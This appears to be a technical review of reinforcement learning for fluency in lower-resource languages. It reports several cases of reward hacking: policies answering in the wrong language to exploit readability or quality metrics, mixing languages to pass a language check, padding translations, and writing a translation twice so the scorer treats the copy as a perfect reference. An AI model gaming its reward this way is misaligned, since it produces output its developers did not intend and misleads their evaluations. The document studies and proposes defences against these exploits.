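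The judge's instructions may also have helped the prose. Under them, the judge checks whether the text is easy to read, whether the tone suits a friendly Norwegian conversation and whether the answer flows without repetition. It also deducts heavily for long answers to simple questions. A judge that graded only correctness would not have discouraged repetitive or bloated writing in the same way.

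The cap of 2 points on English replies mattered because the policy began by answering some prompts in English. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs from the same finetuned checkpoint, the first with a reward for correctness alone and the second with a reward that also covered the target language. The model answered in the target language only in the second run. Training on a model's own text does not replace a language rule. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), optimising against a judge cut the rate of correct script from 98.6% to 24.5% when English output was requested.

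The effect of the KL penalty is unknown because Samuel and colleagues report no run without it. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty would allow a very large change in wording if training continued to the optimum. The low learning rate and limited number of updates may have protected the model's Norwegian more than the penalty did. If so, a much longer run could still damage it.

Pretraining is probably the most important condition. Samuel and colleagues conclude that their method preserves fluency but cannot teach it without a reward for fluency. If a policy rarely produced natural sentences, even a good judge would have few to select.

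*Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages* (2026) shows that results can differ sharply between related languages. Native speakers found that models finetuned on synthetic instructions did as well as those finetuned on human-written ones in the largest Nordic languages, but response quality fell sharply in Icelandic, in which the models were less proficient. That study tested supervised finetuning, so it does not contradict the Norwegian result, but on-policy training depends even more directly on what the model can already write. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests reduced fluency more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, where most versions of the training caused only a minimal drop.

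Some work suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve or improve wording in other languages too. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains translation models with a reward based on translating a text into another language and back. After training, independent language models assigned the translations higher probability in five of the six languages, all but Bhojpuri. Higher probability is only a rough sign of fluency, and translation gives a model less freedom than open-ended conversation does.

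*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning in Tibetan. It keeps the base model, numerical precision and batch scale as similar as possible between the two. However, GPT-5.2 compares the resulting headlines and translations, and its preference between two headlines can depend on content as well as wording.

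The Norwegian team also applied its method in a larger project, described in norallm's *normistral 11b thinking*. The model was first trained on English answers and reasoning from Kimi-K2-Thinking, then on its own responses to prompts in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the other written standard of Norwegian, with Mistral Large as the judge. It scored 55.7% on a test of Bokmål idioms, against 43.7% for Gemma 3 12B and 12.9% for Mistral Nemo. The published results include no fluency scores and no idiom score from before the reinforcement learning, so the model's knowledge of idioms may come entirely from pretraining.

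Llama 3.3 70B compared each model's rewrites and summaries with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The Norwegian model won only 51.9% of the comparisons on rewriting and 54.3% on summarising, while Gemma 3 12B won 86.8% and 77.8%. A developer who chose between the two on the idiom test alone would get the model that handles Norwegian idioms better but, according to that judge, writes much weaker rewrites and summaries.

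## Which multilingual rewards have been gamed, and what happened to the text?

The Norwegian policies stayed fluent, but in several other multilingual experiments training raised the reward and damaged the text. In most of these experiments, researchers trained models to translate or to solve mathematics problems. The damage included answers in the wrong language, repetition and invented detail. Few of the researchers measured whether gaming the reward also made the text less natural, so that is much harder to establish.

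### Answers in the wrong language

Developers can score a translation model's output against human translations, but lower-resource languages have few of these. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses quality estimation, in which a model predicts how good a translation is from only the source sentence and the translation itself. The scorer, MetricX-24, rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

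MetricX does not check whether the translation is in the right language. In one English-to-Chinese example, a Japanese translation scored −3.59, slightly better than the −3.70 for a Chinese translation with invented details. An English paraphrase of the source scored −0.66. An exact copy of the source gets a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates between more than 100 languages, on this reward alone. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. Its spBLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 15.7 to 1.5 for translations from the test languages. The model already made this error before training, so there were plenty of cases to reinforce. Under the tilting formula with their β of 0.01, a steady advantage of only 0.05 points for wrong-language translations would produce this rise if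 training used the raw scores and ran to the optimum.

Their repaired reward, WALAR, gives a translation in the wrong language the lowest possible score:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ q(x,y)+20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is the translation, $y'$ is the translation with any segments in another language masked out, and $q$ is the MetricX score. $F$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. A language identification program checks whether $y$ is in the right language. With this reward, 4.44% of LLaMAX's translations were in the wrong language, fewer than before training.

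A policy can also stop writing in the target language when only part of the reward is faulty. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. Their reward added an accuracy score from BLEURT, a trained metric, to a readability score. The Japanese readability score, jReadability, comes from work on teaching Japanese, but it gives high scores even to text that contains no Japanese.

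Llama 3.2 3B ended up answering in simple English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability (jReadability) and 0.57 for accuracy (BLEURT), a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation of the same passage, from a model trained with the repaired method, scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English answer scored 0.12 lower on BLEURT but 0.59 higher on jReadability.

Ordinary GRPO makes this worse because it adds the rewards before it normalises them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has one of about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

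$$A_g=\sum_i \frac{R_i(g)-\bar R_i}{s_i}$$

$R_i(g)$ is the score of response $g$ on reward $i$, and $\bar R_i$ and $s_i$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that reward. Both correlations are then 0.71.

They also tried a simpler repair for Chinese, a large penalty in the readability score whenever a language identifier classed the output as not Chinese. The results for Llama, in per cent, include GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of each trained model with the original:

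| Training | Non-Chinese output, no penalty | Non-Chinese output, with penalty | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 14.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 71.5 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 70.7 | 1.2 | 28.3 | 69.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.6 | 71.7 | 74.0 |

Either fix alone brought the win rate to about 70%, and using both added little. Skipping the division by the standard deviation did not help, because the readability score still outweighed the accuracy score.

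The penalty requires the developer to know the fault in advance. MO-GRPO does not, but it leaves the fault in the reward and only changes how much weight that reward gets. If the English and Japanese answers above were in the same group, with standard deviations of 0.3 for readability and 0.05 for accuracy, the English answer would gain 0.59 / 0.3, or about 2.0, on readability and lose 0.12 / 0.05, or 2.4, on accuracy, so the Japanese answer would score higher. If the standard deviation for readability were 0.2, the gain would be about 3.0 and the English answer would score higher again.

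A reward that ignores language can have the same effect. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Qwen3-4B was finetuned on reasoning examples in six languages, after which it used the language of the problem in 99.4% of its responses to non-English problems. After a run that rewarded only correctness, it did so in just 8.7%. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.5%, so using English did not make the final model better at mathematics.

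Switching to English may have helped the model finish its answers. After the finetuning, 21.1% of non-English responses never finished, mostly because they got stuck in loops, compared with 3.2% of English ones. A response that never finishes usually gets no reward. Reinforcement learning on correctness cut the non-English failures to 0.3%. But the run that also rewarded answering in the right language cut them to 0.5%, so the model could have learned to finish without switching.

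That run began with the reward $0.7C+0.3\ell$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ scores use of the right language from 0 to 1. A wrong answer in the right language earned 0.3. For the rest of the run, the researchers used $C(0.7+0.3\ell)$, which gives every wrong answer zero. The final model used the right language in 99.8% of responses, and its accuracy was 60.1%. Because the model had already trained on the first reward, this result does not show how well the second would work from the start.

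### Mixed languages that pass a language check

A language check can be a weak point if it gives one verdict on a whole response. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this when they reproduced M-Thinker, a method for training models to reason in the user's language. M-Thinker's reward combines correctness, a language check of this kind, and a score from a judge, DeepSeek-V3, for how well the reasoning aligns across languages.

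In a published example, the model answers a Thai probability question correctly, but its reasoning switches languages mid-sentence. In one line describing a sequence, "first term" is in Korean, "last" is in Thai and "difference" is in Chinese. English and Chinese words appear throughout. The language detector still classed the whole response as Thai, with a probability above 0.9999.

The weak check did not cause this alone. Another run used a language reward for the whole response but no judge, and Wang, Liu and colleagues describe that reward as largely effective. On the MMATH test, 96.9% of the lines in the 4-billion-parameter model's Thai responses counted as Thai in that run, compared with 81.8% with M-Thinker. The researchers suggest that the M-Thinker policy used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge, and included just enough Thai to pass the check.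 This is plausible, but they base it on one reproduction and did not vary the judge.

Their own method calculates the share of lines that are in the target language, ignoring lines that contain only mathematics. If a response has 40 lines, of which 10 are equations and 27 are in Thai, the share is 27/30, or 90%. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the share reaches a threshold. The threshold rises from 10% to 95% as the policy improves, so it can move gradually from English to the target language.

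Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the share of MMATH responses that were correct and had at least 90% of their lines in the right language. Averaged over five languages, the share for the 4-billion-parameter model was 32.3% with their method, 23.4% with M-Thinker and 20.2% with the simple whole-response reward. The gaps were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model (37.1%, 34.0% and 30.2%). The comparison also depends on the cutoff. When they raised it from 80% to 95% of lines, the share fell from 38.2% to 22.9% with M-Thinker, but only from 37.9% to 34.3% with their method.

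A policy could game the new check by putting its English reasoning in one long line and keeping the other lines in the target language. The longest lines did become longer in most of the languages. In French, they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 under the whole-response reward. But the detector classed at least 96.7% of these longest lines as the target language, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged at most 1.6% as mixing languages.

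This rules out the most obvious trick, but not every form of language mixing. DeepSeek-V3 examined only the longest line of each response, and the main results use the same detector as the reward. If every line contained one or two foreign words, the detector might accept every line in both training and evaluation.

Liu and colleagues found mixed languages in translations for another reason. WALAR rewards translations whose words match those of the source, and a word copied from the source matches extremely well. The policy could therefore raise its score by leaving words untranslated, and the language identifier often missed this. Liu and colleagues added a program that finds the foreign segments and masks them before the reward counts matches, so copied words don't raise the score.

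### Padding, duplication and near-copies

A policy can still game the rest of the score even when its output is in the right language. MetricX can also give high scores to translations that add content. In an English-to-Spanish example, the source says only that a doctor discovered extremely drug-resistant tuberculosis in a region of South Africa. The translation adds that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and needs specific drugs, yet it scores −3.11, close to the top of the scale. The added Spanish is readable, so the addition mainly reduces accuracy.

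The word-matching term in WALAR is meant to prevent both padding and omissions. If $m$ is the number of tokens in the source, $n$ the number in the translation and $a$ the number of matched pairs, then

$$P=\frac{a}{n},\qquad R=\frac{a}{m},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 9 of a source's 10 tokens have matches in the translation. If the translation also has 10 tokens, $P$ and $R$ are both 0.9, so $F$ is 0.9 and adds 18 points to the reward. If padding doubles the translation to 20 tokens, $P$ falls to 0.45 and $F$ to 0.6, which adds 12 points. MetricX would have to rate the padded version more than 6 points higher for padding to increase the reward.

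Leaving this term out shows what it does. LLaMAX's results for translations out of the test languages were as follows, where xCOMET is another trained quality metric, adjusted to give the lowest score to text in the wrong language:

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 |

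The model trained with MetricX and the language check as its reward gained 5 points on xCOMET, but its overlap with human translations fell. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen it over the model trained with the full reward.

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to padding. Translations averaged 79 tokens after training with the language check alone and 65 with WALAR, compared with 62 for the human translations. But they averaged 83 tokens before training, so these averages do not show that training added the padding. Training may have failed to remove existing padding, or made the translations worse in some other way.

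Duplication was a more obvious exploit. MetricX can also score a translation against a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation. In early experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the policy wrote the translation twice in every response, so MetricX treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Liu and colleagues did not see this in their larger models, which suggests that the exploit depends on the starting policy as well as the reward.

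Repetition can also appear without a reward. The loops in Qwen3-4B's non-English reasoning appeared after supervised finetuning, and reinforcement learning almost eliminated them. Wang, Liu and colleagues also saw repetition when they finetuned their 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples from a stronger model. On one Japanese mathematics test, the model wrote 96.1% of its lines in Japanese, but it repeated itself so severely that only 0.6% of its answers were correct.

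*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the balance between rewards affects the text in a different task, writing counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation changes an input as little as possible while changing the model's own classification of it. For example, a model might edit a sentence that it labels "sports" until it labels the sentence "politics". *MACRO* samples several edits from the model, ranks them with a combined score and trains the model on the best and worst with DPO. The score rewards reaching the new label, lowering the model's confidence in the old label and changing few characters, but it doesn't measure fluency.

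When the reward for reaching the new label was removed from the score, the model stayed close to the original text, and its success rate fell by an average of 11.65 percentage points. Without the reward for small edits, it changed labels more often, but by rewriting the text heavily. In both cases, the remaining score was easy to satisfy without making a small edit that changed the label.

The evidence that this training harmed fluency is weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity under mGPT, a multilingual language model. With the full score, perplexity improved by an average of 18.63% compared with prompting alone. In Chinese, it improved in six of eight combinations of model and dataset and worsened by only about one point in the other two, from 31.6 to 32.6 and from 27.9 to 28.9. Removing the reward for the new label made fluency moderately worse on this measure.

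Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency for this task. Replacing "team" with "parliament" in a sentence about a football match may raise the sentence's perplexity without making it ungrammatical. The full method also roughly halved the share of texts in the wrong language, which can change the average perplexity even if the texts in the right language are no better written. The study has no ratings from native speakers to separate these effects.

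### Lower-resource languages after the repair

WALAR improved translation most clearly when the model already had some command of the language. LLaMAX's spBLEU for translations into Swahili rose from 13.2 to 17.2, and the share of its output in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%. Qwen3-8B started with much weaker Swahili, and its score rose only from 1.3 to 3.4. As in the Norwegian experiments, on-policy training could improve how the model used its existing knowledge of a language but could not add much new knowledge.

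Some of the measured gain may come from optimising against a metric. After training, LLaMAX scores 17.2 on spBLEU into Swahili, well below the 24.4 of NLLB-200, an older model built for translation. But it scores slightly higher than NLLB-200 on xCOMET (62.2 against 61.3). Liu and colleagues warn that training on one neural metric can also inflate others, so they chose the weight of the word-matching term mainly by spBLEU.

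Their human evaluation gives better evidence of a real improvement. Native speakers compared translations from before and after training. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, the original in 24% and neither in the rest. From English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 10%. They judged overall quality, so these results do not show how much of the improvement was in fluency.

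### Unnatural but grammatical text

Switching to the wrong language is by far the best documented of these failures. Separate groups have observed it with different models and rewards, and the increases are too large to be measurement error. There is less evidence for mixed languages and degenerate text. Some examples are convincing, but duplication appeared only in one very small model, and the Thai case comes from a single reproduction. None of these studies shows that a gamed reward made grammatical text less natural.

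The researchers could easily have missed such a change, because their metrics and judges mostly assess overall quality. Even outputs they present as successes contain unnatural wording. The Japanese translation from MO-GRPO describes people working from ホームワーク, a loanword that normally means school homework. A Chinese translation from WALAR renders "initially showed promise" as 最初显示出希望, almost word for word "initially showed hope", where the human translator used the more idiomatic 有望. The WALAR translation has an xCOMET score of 75, compared with 59 for the original model's version, which contains the same phrase along with other errors. These examples show that unnatural wording can survive training, but they don't show that training caused it.

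WALAR's word-matching term could encourage literal translation. One example is the English "Poor little thing" from the Swedish minimal pairs. If we count whole words for simplicity, the unidiomatic *Stackars lilla sak* matches it word for word, so $F$ is 1 and adds 20 points. If the natural *Din stackare* has only one match, $P$ is 1/2 and $R$ is 1/3, so $F$ is 0.4 and adds 8 points. MetricX would have to rate the natural version more than 12 points higher for it to earn the higher total reward.

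The real gap may be smaller, because the matching program compares words in context and accepts loose matches. When Liu and colleagues raised this term's weight from 20 to 25, spBLEU fell from 19.7 to 16.7, and both neural metrics also got worse. Overly literal translation might explain the drop, but they did not examine the wording.

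## Does rewarding fluency directly work?

None of the rewards that policies gamed in these experiments scored naturalness, and WALAR's may even have favoured literal wording. A developer could instead include fluency in the reward. Three experiments have tried a version of this, and each improved the measure it targeted. In two of them, native readers confirmed an improvement, but a smaller one than the automatic scores suggested. Each of the three rewards covered only part of what makes text fluent.

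### Native answers against their back-translations

One way to teach naturalness is to pair a native speaker's text with an unnatural version of the same text. Guo and colleagues did this with DPO in Chinese. They used the original answers from instruction data written in Chinese as the preferred responses, and created the rejected responses by having a language model translate each answer into English and back. They prompted the model in English because earlier tests had shown that English prompts make a model's Chinese less natural.

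They then discarded pairs whose two versions overlapped too little, which suggested a change of meaning, or so much that the style hardly differed. This left 10,050 training pairs for essay writing and 4,281 for question answering. Paraphrasing the native answers instead of back-translating them worked slightly worse.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the most natural model in their Chinese benchmark, and Qwen2 7B, which had scored clearly worse on both vocabulary and syntax. In the table, lower divergence means the model's text is closer to native text. CMMLU is a Chinese test of general knowledge, scored in per cent. The first figure after each arrow is the result of training on Llama's back-translations, and the second is the result of training on Qwen's.

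| Model and task | Lexical divergence | Syntactic divergence | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, essays | 34.9 → 35.1, 34.6 | 12.6 → 12.6, 11.8 | 55.4 → 55.6, 55.6 |
| Llama, questions | 28.1 → 28.0, 28.0 | 12.2 → 9.4, 9.8 | 55.4 → 55.5, 55.5 |
| Qwen, essays | 41.5 → 40.6, 40.6 | 22.7 → 21.5, 22.4 | 80.1 → 80.3, 80.4 |
| Qwen, questions | 28.1 → 27.6, 26.9 | 12.3 → 10.8, 11.2 | 80.1 → 80.5, 80.5 |

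The models kept their general ability, and their sentence structure became clearly more native in question answering, where syntactic divergence fell by 20% to 23% for Llama and 9% to 12% for Qwen. Vocabulary barely changed. Guo and colleagues found that resampling the texts moved their measures by up to 5%. If they mean 5% of the value, no lexical change exceeds that, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent on both measures.

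In one published example, the untrained Llama ends a story about a table-tennis game with a passive, "the winner was announced", which is grammatical in Chinese but rare and stiff. The trained model writes that whoever was fastest won. No native readers rated the outputs, and the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training pairs, so a model that had only learned how these particular essays and answers are written would also score better.

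The preferred answers are off-policy, like translated answers, but their unfamiliar wording comes from native writers. They can also contain facts unfamiliar to the model, and Guo and colleagues warn that the method might increase hallucination in tasks that depend on knowledge.

A bigger obstacle is the scarcity of such answers. Guo and colleagues found no open French instruction data that wasn't translated. After removing short answers, they had only 958 French examples from Aya, a multilingual collection with native contributions. They didn't test any lower-resource languages.

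### A judge of native-like writing as the reward

Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge instead of native answers. They had already trained the judge, a copy of Qwen3-4B, to predict the grades that native speakers gave for fluency, tone and regional accuracy. They then used it to reward another copy of Qwen3-4B for fluency, tone and tone suited to the region. They left out regional accuracy because the judge was poor at predicting it.

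For each of 3,000 prompts, the policy generated eight responses. The judge compared them in pairs, grading both, and each response's reward was its average grade. If the judge compared every possible pair, it made 28 comparisons per prompt and gave each response seven grades. Whitehouse and colleagues also removed the division by response length from the training loss, because responses otherwise grew too long.

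They compared the policy before and after training on 1,398 test prompts in 47 language varieties, using three judges other than the one that had supplied the reward. Native speakers then rated the responses in ten higher-resource varieties, including German, Hindi, Thai and Tagalog. Wins and losses are for the trained model, in per cent, and grades run from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Varieties | Wins | Losses | Average grade |
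|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 47 | 63.9 | 9.2 | 3.01 → 3.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5 | 21.9 | 3.44 → 4.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9 | 11.3 | 3.21 → 4.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 10 | 69.7 | 9.6 | 3.36 → 4.22 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 3.31 → 3.67 |

Native speakers also preferred the trained model, so the training did some good. But their judgments showed a gain of 0.36 points, compared with 0.86 for the judge model, Llama 4 Scout, in the same ten varieties. The judge overstated the improvement by 0.5 points, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.6. Native speakers preferred the untrained model in more than a third of comparisons and the judge did so in fewer than a tenth, an even larger relative difference.

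The judge and the native speakers gave the untrained model almost the same average grade, 3.36 and 3.31 respectively. The judge graded higher than they did only on text from the trained model, so general leniency doesn't explain the gap. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges may lean towards a "stylistic caricature" of native-like quality. A policy could then earn high grades by exaggerating the features that judges associate with native speakers, for example by using many idioms and local references in an answer where a native speaker would use one or none.

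The grading instructions make this plausible, because the top grade in fluency requires sophisticated punctuation, a great variety of sentence types and effective use of bullet points. Good writers use these things, but a policy can also add them where they don't belong. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test the idea. A simple first step would be to count idioms, bullet points and regional expressions before and after training.

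It is also unclear how much of the gain in the human evaluation comes from fluency. The automated judges' scores rose by an average of 0.89 for fluency and 1.04 for tone, but the human figures combine all three dimensions, so a warmer, more engaging answer could win without being more fluent.

### A parser as the reward

A parser offers a narrower but more reproducible signal. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for writing sentences that a parser could analyse. The experiments covered Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian Bokmål, and mainly used GPT-SW3 1.3B, a small model pretrained on Nordic text. The model continued sentences from their first few tokens, which is a simpler task than answering requests as an assistant does.

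For each opening, the model wrote several continuations. The highest-scoring one became the preferred response, and a continuation about two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. Pairs with too small a difference in reward were dropped, and DPO trained the model on the rest. Further passes repeated this with new text from the updated model. For Danish and Norwegian, the reward was

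$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.5\,c + 0.3\,d + 0.2\,m)$$

Here $c$ is the share of sentences that parse validly, $d$ measures how deep their dependency trees are, and $m$ measures how varied the vocabulary is. All three run from 0 to 1. A continuation with no valid sentence scores −1. The Icelandic reward has a similar form but uses Greynir, a parser that rejects errors in case and agreement.

The share of Danish continuations with at least one valid sentence rose from 69.0% to 96.9% after four passes. In Norwegian, it rose from 66.5% to 94.5% after one pass. Stanza, a parser not used in the reward, also accepted more of the text, with its acceptance rate rising from 86% to 99% in Danish (after two passes) and from 89% to 97.5% in Norwegian.

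Excluding ties, native speakers preferred the trained model's continuations in 69% of Danish comparisons and 80% of Icelandic ones. There were only 44 Danish pairs, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 83%, and it would be wider if any of those pairs were ties. The team also collected ratings for 49 Norwegian pairs, but the paper's abstract cites human preferences only for Danish and Icelandic.

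The variety term turned out to matter. When Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed it in Danish, vocabulary became more repetitive, and even the share of valid continuations fell, from 69% to 61%. The Icelandic results show how a reward and an independent measure can diverge, in per cent of continuations accepted:

| Training | Greynir (the reward) | Stanza (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.8 |
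| DPO on clean and corrupted sentences | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Score-weighted online DPO | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4 | 72.0 |

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that the online methods, GRPO and score-weighted DPO, led to reward hacking and that SAGA did not. The evidence for this contrast is thin. Each Stanza score has a margin of error of about four points, so the online methods' losses of 1 and 4 points could be chance, and so could much of SAGA's gain of 4.5 after one pass. The drop of more than 8 points between SAGA's first and second passes is less likely to be chance. After the second pass, the model scored above its starting point on Greynir and below it on Stanza, which is the pattern the researchers treat as reward hacking in the other methods.

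A parser also can't detect whether a sentence sounds translated. For Danish and Norwegian, a valid sentence needs a subject, a single main verb and at least five tokens. The natural Norwegian farewell *sees neste gang* has three words and no subject, so on its own it would score −1. The calque *jeg vil se deg neste gang* meets all the conditions and would score at least 0.75. The rule suits encyclopaedia prose, which supplied the Danish training sentences, better than conversation.

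Other recent work rewards some aspect of fluency but does not isolate its effect. In the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores translations for fluency, accuracy, consistency and cultural fit, and training uses the combined score. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) avoids learned rewards because policies can exploit them, and rewards a solution for the character sequences it shares with a Swahili reference. This made the output more recognisably Swahili, but the reference is a machine translation, so the reward may also favour translationese.

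### When the measure becomes the target

A score that measures fluency well on ordinary text can become unreliable once a policy trains on it, because the policy also learns to write text that the scorer overrates. Samuel and colleagues avoided this by using their Norwegian fluency scorer only for measurement.

The fluency scorer evaluates the response without the prompt, so if it were used as the reward, a policy could answer every question with the same polished paragraph without lowering its score. Adding a reward for content would prevent that, but the policy might still produce mostly short, safe sentences.

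A second scorer that takes no part in training can reveal such exploits, if its mistakes are different. Suppose the training scorer gives $f = q + e$ and the held-out scorer gives $g = q + u$, where $q$ is true fluency and $e$ and $u$ are their errors. If all three are normally distributed, the errors are independent of $q$, and selection raises the training score by $G$, the held-out score should rise by

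$$ \Delta g = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,G$$

Suppose true fluency, the training scorer's errors and the held-out scorer's errors each have a variance of 1, and the training score rises by 2 points. By Gao and colleagues' formula for a noisy reward, true fluency rises by half as much, or 1 point. If the two scorers' errors are uncorrelated, the held-out score also rises by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out score rises by 1.5 points, which overstates the true gain by half.

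Held-out scorers often share more with the reward than their developers intend. In MENLO, the evaluating judges used the same grading template as the reward, and Llama 4 Scout had also been trained on the same human grades. In SAGA, the held-out parser, Stanza, was trained on different data from the reward parser, but Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues applied the same definition of a valid sentence to its output. Stanza can therefore catch text that scores well only because the reward parser misparses it, but not a policy that has learned to avoid short farewells. The researchers also used Stanza to choose the training settings for Icelandic, so it is a little less independent there.

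A second scorer for Norwegian would need a different pretrained model and different training pairs, such as whole paragraphs in which native speakers had marked faults. Neither the training code nor the choice of checkpoint should depend on this scorer.

Simple warning signs help too. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues flag a model if the reward parser's acceptance rate exceeds Stanza's quality score by more than 0.20, if vocabulary variety falls by more than 0.10, or if over 15% of four-word sequences are repeats. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026), which trains models to write Thai, doesn't use its reward as the main evaluation, because a model could exploit that reward by writing overly long outputs.

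*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, stops a training run if responses exceed twice their original length or if the variety of the output collapses. It also includes a run with random rewards. The same control would be valuable in fluency experiments, because a decline in fluency under random rewards must come from the training rather than from what the scorer rewards.

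Native readers remain the final check because their errors are mostly unrelated to the scorer's. In MENLO, they were the only raters who revealed the overstatement. They need to read text from the end of training, because a scorer that agrees with them at the start may not agree with them on the text the policy later learns to write.

### Four remedies compared

A direct fluency reward competes with three other ways to protect or improve a policy's writing:

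| Remedy | What it requires | How it can fail | Evidence from a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fluency reward | A scorer or parser, an independent second one, and native readers | The policy learns the scorer's idea of good writing | Native speakers preferred the trained model in Danish, Icelandic and MENLO's ten varieties |
| Fluency-blind reward, on-policy text and a KL penalty | Strong pretraining in the language and a judge that understands it | Existing faults remain | Native readers preferred it to training on translations in Norwegian |
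| Debiased judge | Labelled judgements for finetuning and examples of biased text | The judge may ignore good wording along with bad | None so far |
| Native-written preference data | Native answers, or writers to produce them | The policy picks up the genre and facts of the dataset | More native sentence structure in Chinese, with no native readers |

Using a reward that ignores fluency takes the least work when a language already has a well-pretrained model. The policy has no incentive to match a fluency scorer's preferences, so readers only have to check that the prose has not become less fluent. This approach cannot help much if the model already writes translationese, as happened with the Norwegian policy that was first finetuned on translated text.

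Zhang and colleagues evaluated the debiased judge DIBJudge only as a judge, so it is untested as a reward. Because it may not recognise native prose, it makes most sense as a replacement for a judge with a known bias, alongside on-policy training.

Native-written data address the fault most directly, but writing them takes a lot of human labour. If a writer needed 20 minutes per answer, replacing the native answers in Guo and colleagues' smaller training set would take about 1,400 hours. Ratings take less labour per item, but the total still adds up. MENLO contains 23,556 fluency annotations, or about 500 per language variety, covering fewer than 40 prompts in each. For Urdu, native annotators in *Pak3H* (2026) adapt existing material to the local culture and correct its language, which is quicker than writing everything anew but may leave traces of the source text.

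A developer could also combine these remedies by training on-policy with an ordinary judge and adding a fluency term too small to outweigh a difference in content. If the judge gives whole-number scores and the fluency term adds between 0 and 0.5, the term affects the ranking only among answers that the judge scores equally. The developer would also have to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, because it would turn these small differences into full-sized updates whenever the judge's scores were tied.
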